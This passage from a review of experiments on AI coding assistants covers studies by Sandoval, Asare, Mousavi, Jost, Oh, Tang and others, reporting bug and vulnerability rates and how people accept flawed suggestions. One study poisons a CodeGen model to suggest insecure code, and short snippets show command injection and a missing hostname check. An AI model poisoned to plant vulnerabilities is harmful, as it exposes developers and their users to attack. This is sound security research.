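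The 10% margin is a share of the control group's rate, so the more bugs people write without the assistant, the more extra bugs the test allows. Researchers should set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that their data happen to satisfy. Software security has no agreed margin, so Sandoval and colleagues took the 10% from medical trials and published their data so that others could try a different one.

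Axelsson warns that a carelessly run trial can help a treatment pass, because if people barely use it, the two groups will have similar results whatever its effect. That is less of a concern in this trial, since about a third of the assisted students' code came from suggestions. He also points out that the treatment needs to be compared with a good standard. The standard here was student code, and the submissions averaged 0.15 bugs per line, about twice the figure the researchers cite for software in general.

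### The severe bugs

The researchers divided each student's bug count by the number of lines of code, then averaged the results within each group. They did this for all bugs and for severe bugs, first in the functions that compiled (those the computer could turn into a runnable program) and then in those that also passed the tests. The assisted group had the lower average in all four comparisons. The gap was largest for severe bugs in functions that passed the tests, where the assisted group's average was 22% lower.

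The non-inferiority test for severe bugs gave a p-value of 0.04 for functions that compiled and 0.06 for functions that passed the tests. Only the first is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper describes both as significant. The second result matters more in practice, because people are more likely to use code that seems to work. The assisted group's average on this measure was 22% below the control group's, so the result missed the threshold only because the students varied so much and there were so few of them.

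The measured rate of critical bugs per line went down with Codex, but later accounts sometimes mistake the 10% margin for the result. For example, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, say that Codex increased critical bugs by at most 10%, which sounds like a measured increase.

The rate per function gives a less favourable picture. The researchers published a table of severe bugs for each of the 11 functions, but its totals do not match the sum of its rows, so both versions are given here:

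| Severe bugs per function | Assisted | Control | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled, published totals | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.02 |
| Functions that compiled, sum of rows | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| Functions that passed tests, published totals | 2.24 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| Functions that passed tests, sum of rows | 2.11 | 2.13 | 2.33 |

Among functions that compiled, the assisted group had 6% or 8% more severe bugs, depending on which version is right. Among those that passed the tests, it had 5% more or 1% fewer. These differences are small, but the assistant looks slightly helpful or slightly harmful depending on whether bugs are counted per line or per function.

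The results also varied between functions in ways the overall averages don't show. In code that compiled, assisted students made significantly fewer severe errors when removing duplicates (0.93 per function compared with 1.67) and when finding the most expensive item. They made significantly more when updating an item (3.67 compared with 2.71).

### Where the bugs came from

The editor logged every suggestion from the model, so the researchers could match the assisted students' finished code against the log. The students had written 63% of the 564 bugs in that code themselves. Suggestions they had accepted accounted for 36%, with 16% accepted word for word and 20% with changes.

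The students had also written 60% of the lines, so bugs were about as common in their code as in the model's, and the result does not mean that they were worse programmers than the model. The labels for who wrote the code are also imprecise, because a student may type out a bad idea after seeing it in a suggestion, and a model that continues existing code tends to repeat the mistakes already in it.

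The researchers followed one bug more closely. The program should make its own copy of an item's name when storing it, but many students stored only the text's address. This is dangerous because another part of the program may later release that memory and reuse it. The bug was in the finished code of 24 of the 29 assisted students. For 17 of them, it first appeared in a suggestion. The other seven first wrote it themselves, and the model then usually suggested it too.

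These 24 students all ended up with the bug. They saw it in 230 suggestions and accepted 53 of them, or 23%. That 23% is close to an acceptance rate for flawed suggestions, but it leaves out students who avoided the bug altogether. It also counts every suggestion separately, and an inline assistant can offer the same thing again at each pause, so a student can turn down a flaw many times and still end up with it. One student saw the bug 69 times and accepted it five times.

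For comparison, the researchers also used three Codex models to generate 30 complete programs without a human programmer, asking for one function at a time. They kept the first version that compiled and gave up on a function after ten failed attempts. This imitates someone who accepts any suggestion that compiles. These programs did about as well as the assisted students' code, slightly worse on the basic tests and slightly better on a harder set.

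Only five of the 30 programs, all from code-cushman-001, went through the security audit, because reading them by hand took so long. Their severe-bug rates, in the last column of the table above, were close to the students', but five programs are too few to show whether the students' review made the model's code safer.

Sandoval and colleagues concluded that the assistant had little effect on security in this setting and that such models "do not introduce new security risks". The first claim is reasonable if bugs are counted per line of code that compiles. The second goes too far, since the test allowed for an increase of up to 10% in severe bugs and the trial covered a single assignment in one language.

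The lead author, Sandoval, has since drawn narrower conclusions. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), he says that programmers all write so many bugs in C that a difference between the groups could get lost among them, and that code no worse than the control group's is not necessarily safe. He adds that the answer could be the reverse for a web application, where the typical flaws involve injection and checks on who is allowed to log in.

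## Later trials with GitHub Copilot

In the first two trials, both teams built their own tools on Codex models instead of using GitHub Copilot. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, repeated the comparison with Copilot, which also ran on Codex at the time. Their trial is now mostly of historical interest, but later papers cite it as a sign that Copilot improves security on hard problems, a claim the data support only weakly.

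### A sign-in function and a file of transactions

Of the 25 participants, 23 were students and 19 had never used Copilot. Each person solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. One problem called for a function that signs a user in to an application, and the other for code that carries out the transactions listed in a file and then renames the file. Asare and colleagues told everyone to write secure code and let them consult anything except other AI coding tools. They varied the order of the problems and which one came with Copilot, but assigned people to these arrangements in rotation, not at random.

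Two reviewers checked each program against a fixed list of weaknesses, 11 for the sign-in function and 12 for the transactions. A program's score was the percentage of these weaknesses it avoided, so a program with two of the 11 scored 81.82. Every weakness counted equally, so a memory leak, where a program never releases memory it has finished using, lowered the score as much as an SQL injection. The analysis covered only programs that compiled and passed some basic tests, which left 20 sign-in functions and 18 transaction programs.

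| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, median score | 81.82 | 81.82 |
| Sign-in, average weaknesses per program | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Transactions, median score | 54.17 | 41.67 |
| Transactions, average weaknesses per program | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The transactions were harder, in that people took longer over them and scored lower, and here the Copilot group did better. But the difference was less than one weakness per program, in a comparison of ten programs with eight. The p-values were 0.36 for the transactions and 0.44 for the sign-in function, so neither result is good evidence of any effect. The researchers noticed the gap in difficulty only after the trial had started, so they had not set out to test whether Copilot helps more on hard problems. Two problems would not be enough to test that, because they differ in many ways besides difficulty.

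Asare and colleagues suggest that people who are struggling stop thinking about security and just want code that works, while Copilot's suggestions stay as safe or unsafe as before. If so, Copilot would help people who have stopped thinking about security and might harm those who haven't. The researchers could not check this explanation with their data.

Participants accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions, good and bad alike, and later edited about a fifth of the ones they accepted. The researchers tried to trace each vulnerability to either Copilot or the participant but gave up, because participants kept changing the code and a flaw often existed only in the finished file.

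### Secure connections and Gmail in Java

Mousavi and colleagues published a larger trial, with professionals, in July 2026. They recruited 44 Java developers through the website Freelancer and gave each two tasks, again one with Copilot and one without. This time the assignment was random, and for each task 22 people had Copilot and 22 did not. Participants could use all of Copilot's features, including inline completions and chat, and it ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Everyone could search the web and knew that the researchers would judge the code on security as well as on whether it worked. The team recorded participants' screens and excluded five people for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the task they were meant to do without it.

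The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 developers managed it, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to write a program that counted the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. It had to use Google OAuth, which lets a program access part of someone's Google account without being given their password. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got it working, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 in an average of 62 minutes without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007) after the researchers adjusted for experience and background.

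None of the programs, written with or without Copilot, was fully secure. Two reviewers looked for known misuses, which are ways of calling a security library that make a program vulnerable. On the Gmail task, they also reviewed programs that needed only minor changes to run.

| Misuse | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection: outdated or unspecified protocol version | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
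| Connection: accepts any certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Connection: no hostname check | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Gmail: no "state" value | All | All |
| Gmail: no PKCE | All | All |
| Gmail: no authentication of the service provider | All | All |
| Gmail: sends data without encryption | 2 programs | None |

The "state" value is a random number that ties Google's reply to the request the program made. PKCE proves that the program collecting an access code is the one that asked for it. Developers in both groups also left the application's secret, which identifies it to Google, in the code or in an unencrypted file. Some also saved users' access tokens unencrypted, although the task did not require them to save tokens.

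The first row of the table includes both developers who chose an old version of the protocol and developers who specified no version. Specifying no version is dangerous only if the machine's defaults are unsafe.

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot added no security risk in this setting. The misuse rates are consistent with this, but every control program was insecure, so there was little room for Copilot to look worse. Copilot also doubled the number of insecure programs that worked, from 10 to 20, while the proportion of insecure programs stayed at 100%. A program has to connect to Gmail before it can leak anyone's mail, so a company that released every working program would have more vulnerabilities with Copilot, even though no individual program was worse.

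### A certificate for the wrong server

The missing hostname check is easy to overlook because the code works perfectly without it. A simplified version of the connection task might look like this:

```java
SSLSocketFactory factory =
    (SSLSocketFactory) SSLSocketFactory.getDefault();
SSLSocket socket =
    (SSLSocket) factory.createSocket("mail.example.com", 993);
socket.startHandshake();
```

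When the program connects, the server presents a certificate, a signed document that ties a server's name to an encryption key. The program has to check that a recognised authority issued the certificate and that the name on it matches the intended server. Java's default settings do only the first check here.

Suppose an attacker owns `evil.example` and has a valid certificate for it. The attacker intercepts the connection to `mail.example.com`, perhaps on a café's wireless network, and presents that certificate. The program checks that the certificate is genuine but not which name it was issued for, so it accepts the certificate and encrypts everything in a way the attacker can read.

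The repair is three lines before the handshake:

```java
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

A test that connects to the right server succeeds with or without these lines. To expose the flaw, a developer would have to set up a server with the wrong certificate and see whether the program rejects it. Someone who thinks to do that probably already knows about the check.

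Only three of the 44 developers wrote code that accepts any certificate, because Java checks the issuer unless the programmer replaces that check. All 44 left out the name check, which the programmer has to add. The library's defaults made far more difference in this trial than Copilot did, and Mousavi and colleagues argue from the results that libraries should be safe by default.

### What the developers asked for and believed

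Two of the 44 developers deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Five others mentioned it by pasting in wording from the task description.

One developer had a working Gmail program and asked Copilot to review its security. Copilot recommended, among other things, storing credentials in encrypted files or a secure vault. The developer then stopped without changing anything. The other began the connection task by telling Copilot that it was a security expert. Copilot's first answer still had all three connection misuses, including code that accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. The developer asked Copilot to double-check the security, and it restored Java's normal certificate check.

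After each task, participants rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. On the connection task, only three people without Copilot and one with it said that they had not. On the Gmail task, five without it and two with it said so. Calculated from the published percentages across both tasks, participants agreed that their code was secure in 31 of 44 answers with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. So these developers were overconfident, but not more so with Copilot, whereas Perry and colleagues had found higher confidence among people with an assistant.

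The researchers then tested what would have happened if more people had asked for a security review. They added "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices" to the end of each of the 38 chat sessions they still had. On the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified protocol, and the only case where the code accepted any certificate. It corrected 42% of the missing hostname checks, and in 45% of the remaining cases it mentioned the problem without fixing it. Those percentages are consistent with 19 sessions, in which Copilot fixed the problem in eight, only mentioned it in five and did neither in six.

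On the Gmail task, the extra request helped much less. Copilot advised people to protect secrets and tokens, but the methods it suggested for tokens, such as hidden files, were weak. It neither fixed nor mentioned the lack of a state value, PKCE or authentication of Google's server. A developer who asked for a review and got back a tidier program with some sensible advice could easily have concluded that no more fixes were needed.

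This test ran GPT-4o on finished chats, with no developer deciding whether to use the new code. A better answer is useful only if someone acts on it, and one developer ignored the review they had asked for.

### Free and paid Gemini

The largest of these security trials used Google's Gemini. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired developers through the freelancing site Upwork to write Python code for part of a web application where users register, log in and keep a list of links. One group worked without AI, one had the free version of Gemini, and one had Gemini Advanced, a paid version launched in 2024. The researchers asked all the developers to pay attention to security.

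The researchers removed 30 people who broke the rules on AI use, including seven in the control group who had used it. That left 53 in each group. Forty-seven people without AI, 41 with free Gemini and 50 with paid Gemini wrote working code, and the security analysis covered only their programs. Each program could earn up to five points, one for storing passwords safely and one for avoiding each of four vulnerabilities. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

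| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Jost and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups, though the result leans towards a benefit. In their regression, the odds of earning a point were 54% higher with paid Gemini than without AI. The p-value was 0.065 after a correction for comparing three groups, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial does not support the idea that Gemini made security worse overall.

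The clearest gain was in password storage. Across the two Gemini groups, 17 of 91 programs stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19 of 47 written without AI. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.01, but this is the largest of five differences, so some of it may be luck.

Gemini made little difference to cross-site request forgery flaws, which let a malicious page make a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. Cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker's text run as code in another user's browser, were slightly more common with free Gemini and less common with paid Gemini. Few developers seem to have considered either type of flaw. Only four said they had taken steps against request forgery and two mentioned scripting, while 19 said they had guarded against SQL injection. Gemini may have helped most with flaws that developers already knew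 to ask about, but the researchers collected only the finished code and a survey, so they could not see what developers asked it.

One developer said that Gemini's first version of the login code stored passwords in plain text. Another changed how Gemini passed values to a database query, then found that Gemini had been right. This underreliance could have led to an injection flaw.

People with no security background scored 1.80 on average without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini. Those with some background scored 1.81 and 2.00. Jost and colleagues wonder whether people who feel sure of their security skills pay less attention. Each subgroup had only 19 to 31 people, so the pattern may not replicate. People with more years of programming experience tended to write safer code, regardless of group.

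### Bugs and maintainability

Other recent trials examined bugs or how easy the code was to work on later, rather than security. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, asked volunteers to repair nine faulty programs in two hours. The programs were in Eiffel, a language in which programmers state exactly what each routine must achieve. A tool called a prover checks mathematically whether the code does it, so participants learned at once if a repair had failed. The researchers assigned people at random, but four people in the AI group did not turn up, leaving 10 with GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 15 without AI.

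The group without AI solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer incorrect solutions. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task. In the recordings, Huang and colleagues saw people repeatedly try a wrong suggestion, fail the check, ask again and get another wrong one. People rarely pasted the model's code, and a pasted repair ended up in a final version only once. The wrong suggestions seem to have hurt results by using up time. Novices did better with the model than without it, while experienced programmers did worse. The researchers did not attempt statistical tests because the study had only 25 participants. Neither group could use a search engine, as they could in normal work.

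Code that passes every test can also be hard for the next developer to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, studied this in two stages with 151 people, nearly all of them professionals. In the first stage, participants submitted 76 solutions for a new feature in a Java web application, about half of them written with AI. People who preferred working with AI used it, so this stage was not randomised. In the second, 75 other developers, working without AI, each extended a randomly assigned solution. They took a median of 136 minutes with code written with AI and 173 minutes with code written without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). An automated measure of code quality showed no significant difference either.

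Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people for the second stage but had only 75, enough to reliably detect only a large effect. They also discarded any solution that failed the acceptance tests, so the trial cannot show whether AI led people to submit more broken code. A hidden vulnerability also wouldn't necessarily slow down the next developer.

Their review of earlier work includes two workplace experiments with some information on bugs. At ANZ Bank, about 100 people wrote short Python programs, and those using Copilot finished 42.3% faster with fewer bugs. Three randomised trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and their only measure of quality was how often the code built successfully. Builds succeeded significantly less often with Copilot at Accenture, but there was no difference in the pooled results from all three companies.

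### No trial of a 2026 frontier model

None of these trials gave developers a frontier model from 2026. Mousavi's trial came out in July 2026 but used a model from 2024, and Borg and colleagues finished collecting data in January 2025, before coding agents were common. None of the trials measured how secure code is when an agent writes most of it and a person only reviews it.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes studies of coding agents as few, with mixed results. The controlled experiment it discusses, by Becker and colleagues, timed developers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developers thought Cursor had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations, but the experiment's main result concerned time, and the agent was much more limited than current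 ones.

Such trials are also getting harder to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that more developers were declining to join its new speed experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Those who still agree may gain less from AI, and METR considers its new data unreliable for estimating the current effect on speed. In Jost and colleagues' pilot, a participant quit after being assigned to the group without AI. The researchers then did not tell later recruits that the study was about AI, and seven people in the control group used it anyway.

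## Experiments with planted flaws and labelled code

In the trials described so far, researchers had to work out afterwards which suggestions were wrong. Sandoval and colleagues did this for one bug by searching a log of every suggestion, and Asare and colleagues gave up trying to trace flaws to their source. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an error in a suggestion, showing it to every participant and counting how many still have it in their finished work.

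Planting errors makes an experiment less realistic. Participants may check an assistant with planted errors more closely than a real one once they have seen it fail, or less closely if they don't notice the errors. The planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself. Participants also know that no customer will suffer if they miss one.

### Insecure suggestions for professional developers

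*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 30 professional developers from three companies worked on three Python tasks. The developers had ten years of programming experience on average, and 12 of them worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten used a chat-style generator, which wrote code from an English description. Ten used a completion tool, which suggested the next bit of code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on CodeGen, a small model by today's standards. The researchers had altered it to suggest insecure code for these tasks, and told participants only afterwards.

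One task was to encrypt users' social security numbers. The tools suggested a key that looked random but was written into the program, so anyone who obtained the code could decrypt the numbers. They also suggested a weak encryption mode called ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of text identically and so reveals patterns. Another task was to find students in a database by their major, and the tools inserted the user's text directly into the SQL command, as in the note search at the start. The last task was to look up a domain name's internet address by running a system command.

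The table shows how many developers had each flaw in their code and, in brackets, how many of them got it from the tool's suggestion. One person without a tool did not complete the encryption task.

| Flaw | No tool | Completion tool | Chat-style generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
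| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

The SQL row shows a high acceptance rate with no net effect. Nine of the ten generator users accepted the unsafe query, but nine of the ten people without a tool also wrote an unsafe one. For the encryption mode, nearly everyone without a tool chose a safe one, so the generator raised the error rate by 69 percentage points.

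The baselines differed because of where people got their code. Developers without a tool looked up encryption on the web, and four of them found the same page, whose example used a random key and a secure mode. Others followed the library's official documentation, which recommended the secure mode. The developers knew SQL from their daily work and felt more confident about that task than about the other two, but almost all of them got it wrong.

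The completion tool's lower figures don't show how many of the people who saw the planted flaw accepted it. Most people in the group using the tool started by searching the web. Five of the ten pasted in code they found there, and the tool offered nothing when they pasted a complete snippet, so some of them may never have seen the flaw. Three others typed out code from web pages and often ignored the tool's suggestions.

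Oh and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the three groups. Their test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 118 outcomes as independent, but most participants contributed four outcomes each, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Simple tests comparing the generator with no tool, one flaw at a time, give p-values of about 0.006 for the encryption mode, 0.01 for the key and 0.07 for command injection. The harm in the encryption task is hard to attribute to chance, but it came from a tool that the researchers had set up to give bad advice.

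### A lookup that runs a second command

The insecure suggestion for the domain lookup worked like this:

```python
def find_ip_address(domain):
    return subprocess.check_output("nslookup " + domain, shell=True)
```

With `shell=True`, Python passes the whole line to the operating system's command interpreter. If a visitor enters `example.com; cat /etc/passwd`, the interpreter takes the semicolon as the end of one command and goes on to run the next, which prints a file listing the machine's user accounts. A safer version starts the lookup program directly:

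```python
def find_ip_address(domain):
    return subprocess.check_output(["nslookup", domain])
```

The lookup program now receives everything the visitor typed as a single value, and the semicolon has no special effect. Eight of the ten developers who had no tool avoided the flaw, apparently without thinking about it. They left out the `shell` option, and Python's default is the safe setting. Defaults also protected the Java developers in Mousavi's trial.

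One security specialist in the generator group kept `shell=True` but added a filter for special characters, and Oh and colleagues counted the result as secure. The filter they published rejects only two characters, neither of them a semicolon, so the attack above would still get through. Counting this result as insecure would put the generator group at eight out of ten.

### Why the developers accepted the code

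In interviews afterwards, most generator users said they had focused on whether the code's logic was right. They typed a short request, skimmed the answer and used it largely unchanged. Four were not confident that they understood the code but submitted it once it met the task's requirements. One rejected two suggestions because he doubted that the code would work, and security was not his main worry.

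Lack of time also mattered. Most of the security specialists already knew about the dangers when the interviewers raised them, and some had guessed that the study was about security, but they said they had put getting the code to work first. In the completion group, three of the four specialists accepted the weak encryption mode, while none of the six other developers did. Those numbers are far too small to show that expertise makes developers more likely to accept weak code, but they suggest that expertise alone does not prevent it.

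One of the three had first chosen a secure mode. His program then failed for an unrelated reason, and while fixing it he accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB. When he got an error about the key's length, he also accepted the fixed key, saying he "wasn't up for figuring out the key length". A developer who avoided the tool on one task said that starting with a suggestion stopped her from considering other solutions.

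These accounts fit the theory that people do the checks that take little effort. Participants could run the code in seconds and find out what they cared about. But they explained their behaviour afterwards, to researchers who had just asked them about security.

In a more recent experiment, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, had 76 freelance developers write code to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, a ChatGPT-like assistant suggested MD5, an outdated function so fast that an attacker who steals the stored values can test huge numbers of guesses. Of the developers who had received a notice about insecure AI recommendations, 32% still accepted a weak suggestion, mistakenly thinking it secure. Because the notice gave them a reason to be suspicious, this figure doesn't show how many would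 accept the code in ordinary use.

### Repairing Copilot's own mistakes

Researchers can make the flaws more natural by collecting a model's own errors. For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote requests that led an early version of GitHub Copilot to produce buggy Java. They then asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair the code while a camera tracked their eyes. Participants had 20 minutes for each of three small projects and could use Copilot but not the web.

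There were 12 bugs. In a program for managing a zoo, Copilot's code for creating a lion set the colour of the lion's feathers. In a path-finding exercise, Copilot wrote a series of `if` statements that returned the sample answers instead of working them out. Code like that can pass the sample tests and fail on everything else.

The researchers told a random half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group (p = 0.042). They also spent longer looking (about 254 seconds of steady gaze per task, compared with 207) and reported more effort. Of the 14 people who had not been told, 11 never realised that an AI had written the code.

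Even people whose only task was to find and fix errors left about half of them in place. They may have noticed some of these bugs but too late to fix them, or fixed them badly, so the share they overlooked may be smaller. The benefit of being told is also uncertain because each group had only 14 people. The informed group tended to use Copilot more during the repairs, which could explain part of the difference.

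Eleven of the 28 participants praised the code's style and readability, and some rated it above code written by people. This is consistent with the fluency account, but the experiment had no untidy version of the code for comparison.

People may look less closely at code while writing it than when someone has asked them to check it. Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, tracked programmers' eyes as they worked with either Copilot or a human partner. The programmers looked at the code less often, and for less time in total, when working with Copilot. They may have trusted Copilot too much, or its code may have needed less reading. We cannot tell which from eye movements alone, because they do not show whether anyone missed a bug.

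### Human code with a false label

When people read AI-written code differently, the cause might be the code itself or their beliefs about AI. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated these causes by using only human-written code and labelling some of it as AI-generated. Their 32 participants, from 20 software organisations, each reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. The code came from two open-source projects, in versions that predate Copilot and ChatGPT.

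The labels named an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the time and the request that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated the labels, so some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. The result therefore could not come from some passages being harder than others.

An eye tracker records fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot. Participants fixated for longer on labelled code. The label added about five seconds, or a third, to a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made no meaningful difference to very short, simple code.

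The length of the jumps did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming, so they conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. This conclusion depends on how well jump length measures thoroughness. Someone who reads a passage line by line twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who does so once, but might find the bug only on the second reading.

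The results cannot show whether the extra time helped reviewers catch errors, though the experiment could have tested this. The researchers had added faults to the files, such as a wrong variable or function call, but only to make the reviews realistic, and they did not score whether anyone found them. They also told participants that they would not assess their performance, so reviewers may have looked less hard than they would at work.

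Part of the extra time may also have come from the request printed in the label, because comparing code with a specification takes time no matter who wrote the code. Fourteen participants said they had used the request, either to check that the code did what was requested or to understand what the code was meant to do.

In the interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had looked for different things depending on what they expected of AI. Those who trusted it more focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logic. A reviewer who trusts AI with logic could spend an extra minute on a labelled function and still miss a logical error.

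### Labels and the decision to accept

Older experiments with labels used automatic bug-repair programs rather than language models. In a 2020 eye-tracking study, Bertram and colleagues showed people patches (small changes that fix a bug) labelled as written by a human or a machine. According to Tang and colleagues, automated tools had produced all of them. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers of the "machine" patches shifted their gaze from the code towards the tests, but the length of their eye movements did not change. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) adds that participants preferred the patches they thought a human had written, citing readability and coding style.

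Preferences like these could make people reject more bad code, more good code, or both. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) review two experiments on such decisions in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. In 2020, Huang, Leach and colleagues had 37 students review code changes labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often, which could equally be underreliance or caution.

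In a 2026 experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was labelled as coming from a human or an AI, whether it was correct, and how complex the code was. They found no good evidence that the label affected decisions. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

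This seems to conflict with what developers say about themselves. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% reported that they demand more evidence before approving a change written by AI. They may well do so at work, where a change comes with a history and someone has to maintain it, but Singh's much larger experiment gives little reason to expect a label alone to stop bad code. Tang's participants did better when they knew the code's origin, but they had been asked to repair the code and had 20 minutes and a running program to work with.

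Complexity matters more for current tools than for those in these experiments. Participants in every experiment judged a function, a revision, or one or two files, whereas a coding agent can change many files at once.

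## Experiments with suggested edits to text

People accepted bad edits from software long before it could write whole sentences. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues had 65 students edit a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them, marking suspect words with wavy lines, and off for the other 28.

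The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged and five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". It also had five correct passages that the checker wrongly flagged. The team counted the errors of each kind in the finished letter, and used admissions-test scores to split the students into stronger and weaker halves by verbal ability.

With the checker on, students with higher and lower verbal ability both left fewer of the errors it flagged, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. Both groups did much worse with the checker than without it on passages it wrongly flagged, and verbal ability made no difference. On errors the checker missed, the stronger students did much better than the weaker ones when they worked without it. With the checker on, the stronger students left about twice as many of these errors and lost their advantage.

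In Skitka's terms, students made commission errors when they followed the checker's advice and introduced mistakes into correct text, and omission errors when they missed mistakes it hadn't flagged. Galletta and colleagues suspected that people stopped looking for mistakes because the software seemed to be doing it for them. But only half of the items flagged in the letter were real mistakes, so a checker that is usually right could still do more good than harm.

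The Daily Northwestern (2003) reported earlier results from 33 undergraduates. Those with higher verbal scores left an average of 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while those with lower scores left 12.3 and 17. Two of these averages are above 15, so the team must have counted errors differently from the 15-item scoring described above.

One of Galletta's examples shows how a false alarm can change the meaning of a sentence. In "Multiple regression was run", Word suggests changing "regression" to "regressions", and then "was" to "were". The result is grammatical, but multiple regression is a single statistical method, and the sentence now reports several analyses instead of one.

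### Misspelt suggestions for a cover letter

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) planted errors in suggestions from a generative assistant. They asked 48 people with little experience of such tools to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The assistant ran on an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model and offered up to five ways to continue whenever a participant pressed Tab. Two of every five suggestions had a grammar or spelling mistake. The researchers chose these kinds of mistakes because people generally agree on what counts as one and can fix them easily.

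A random half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant worked. Of the suggestions the second group accepted, 22.6% had a planted mistake, compared with 14.6% for the first group. The second group's finished letters also contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues had expected the longer explanation to make people more careful.

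Those percentages are shares of the accepted suggestions, not acceptance rates for flawed suggestions. People accepted about two suggestions for every three times they pressed Tab, and each press could show them two flawed ones. Multiplying the group averages gives a rough acceptance rate of 5% after the short video and 8% after the long one. Even these figures may be too high, because some people accepted a suggestion and then corrected it. People choosing at random would have picked flawed suggestions 40% of the time, so both groups avoided the mistakes fairly well.

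The evidence that the explanation did harm is weak. The difference between 14.6% and 22.6% had a p-value of 0.084. The number of flawed suggestions accepted per word of the letter differed more clearly (p = 0.015). However, the group that saw the long video had fewer native English speakers, and the p-value rose to 0.073 after adjusting for native language. In the eight-person pilot, the difference went the other way, with 22% after the short video and 11% after the long one.

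### Eight suggestions on a student's own draft

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) used flaws that take more knowledge to recognise than misspellings do. Students in a university data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each student's draft, four sound and four deliberately flawed.

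| Subject | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Add accurate, relevant theory | Add an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
| Data | Add useful detail about collecting the data | Add an irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | Improve the method in a workable way | Interpret the results illogically |
| Writing | Fix a real problem with clarity, organisation or grammar | Put the main hypothesis after a long background section |

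One of the researchers checked 152 of the suggestions and found that 147 were as intended. The other five were supposed to be sound but had some fault, such as overstating a theory.

Students saw all eight suggestions at once, along with a notice that AI content can include mistakes, and chose which of them the model should apply to their draft. The main comparison covered 129 students, randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

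| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

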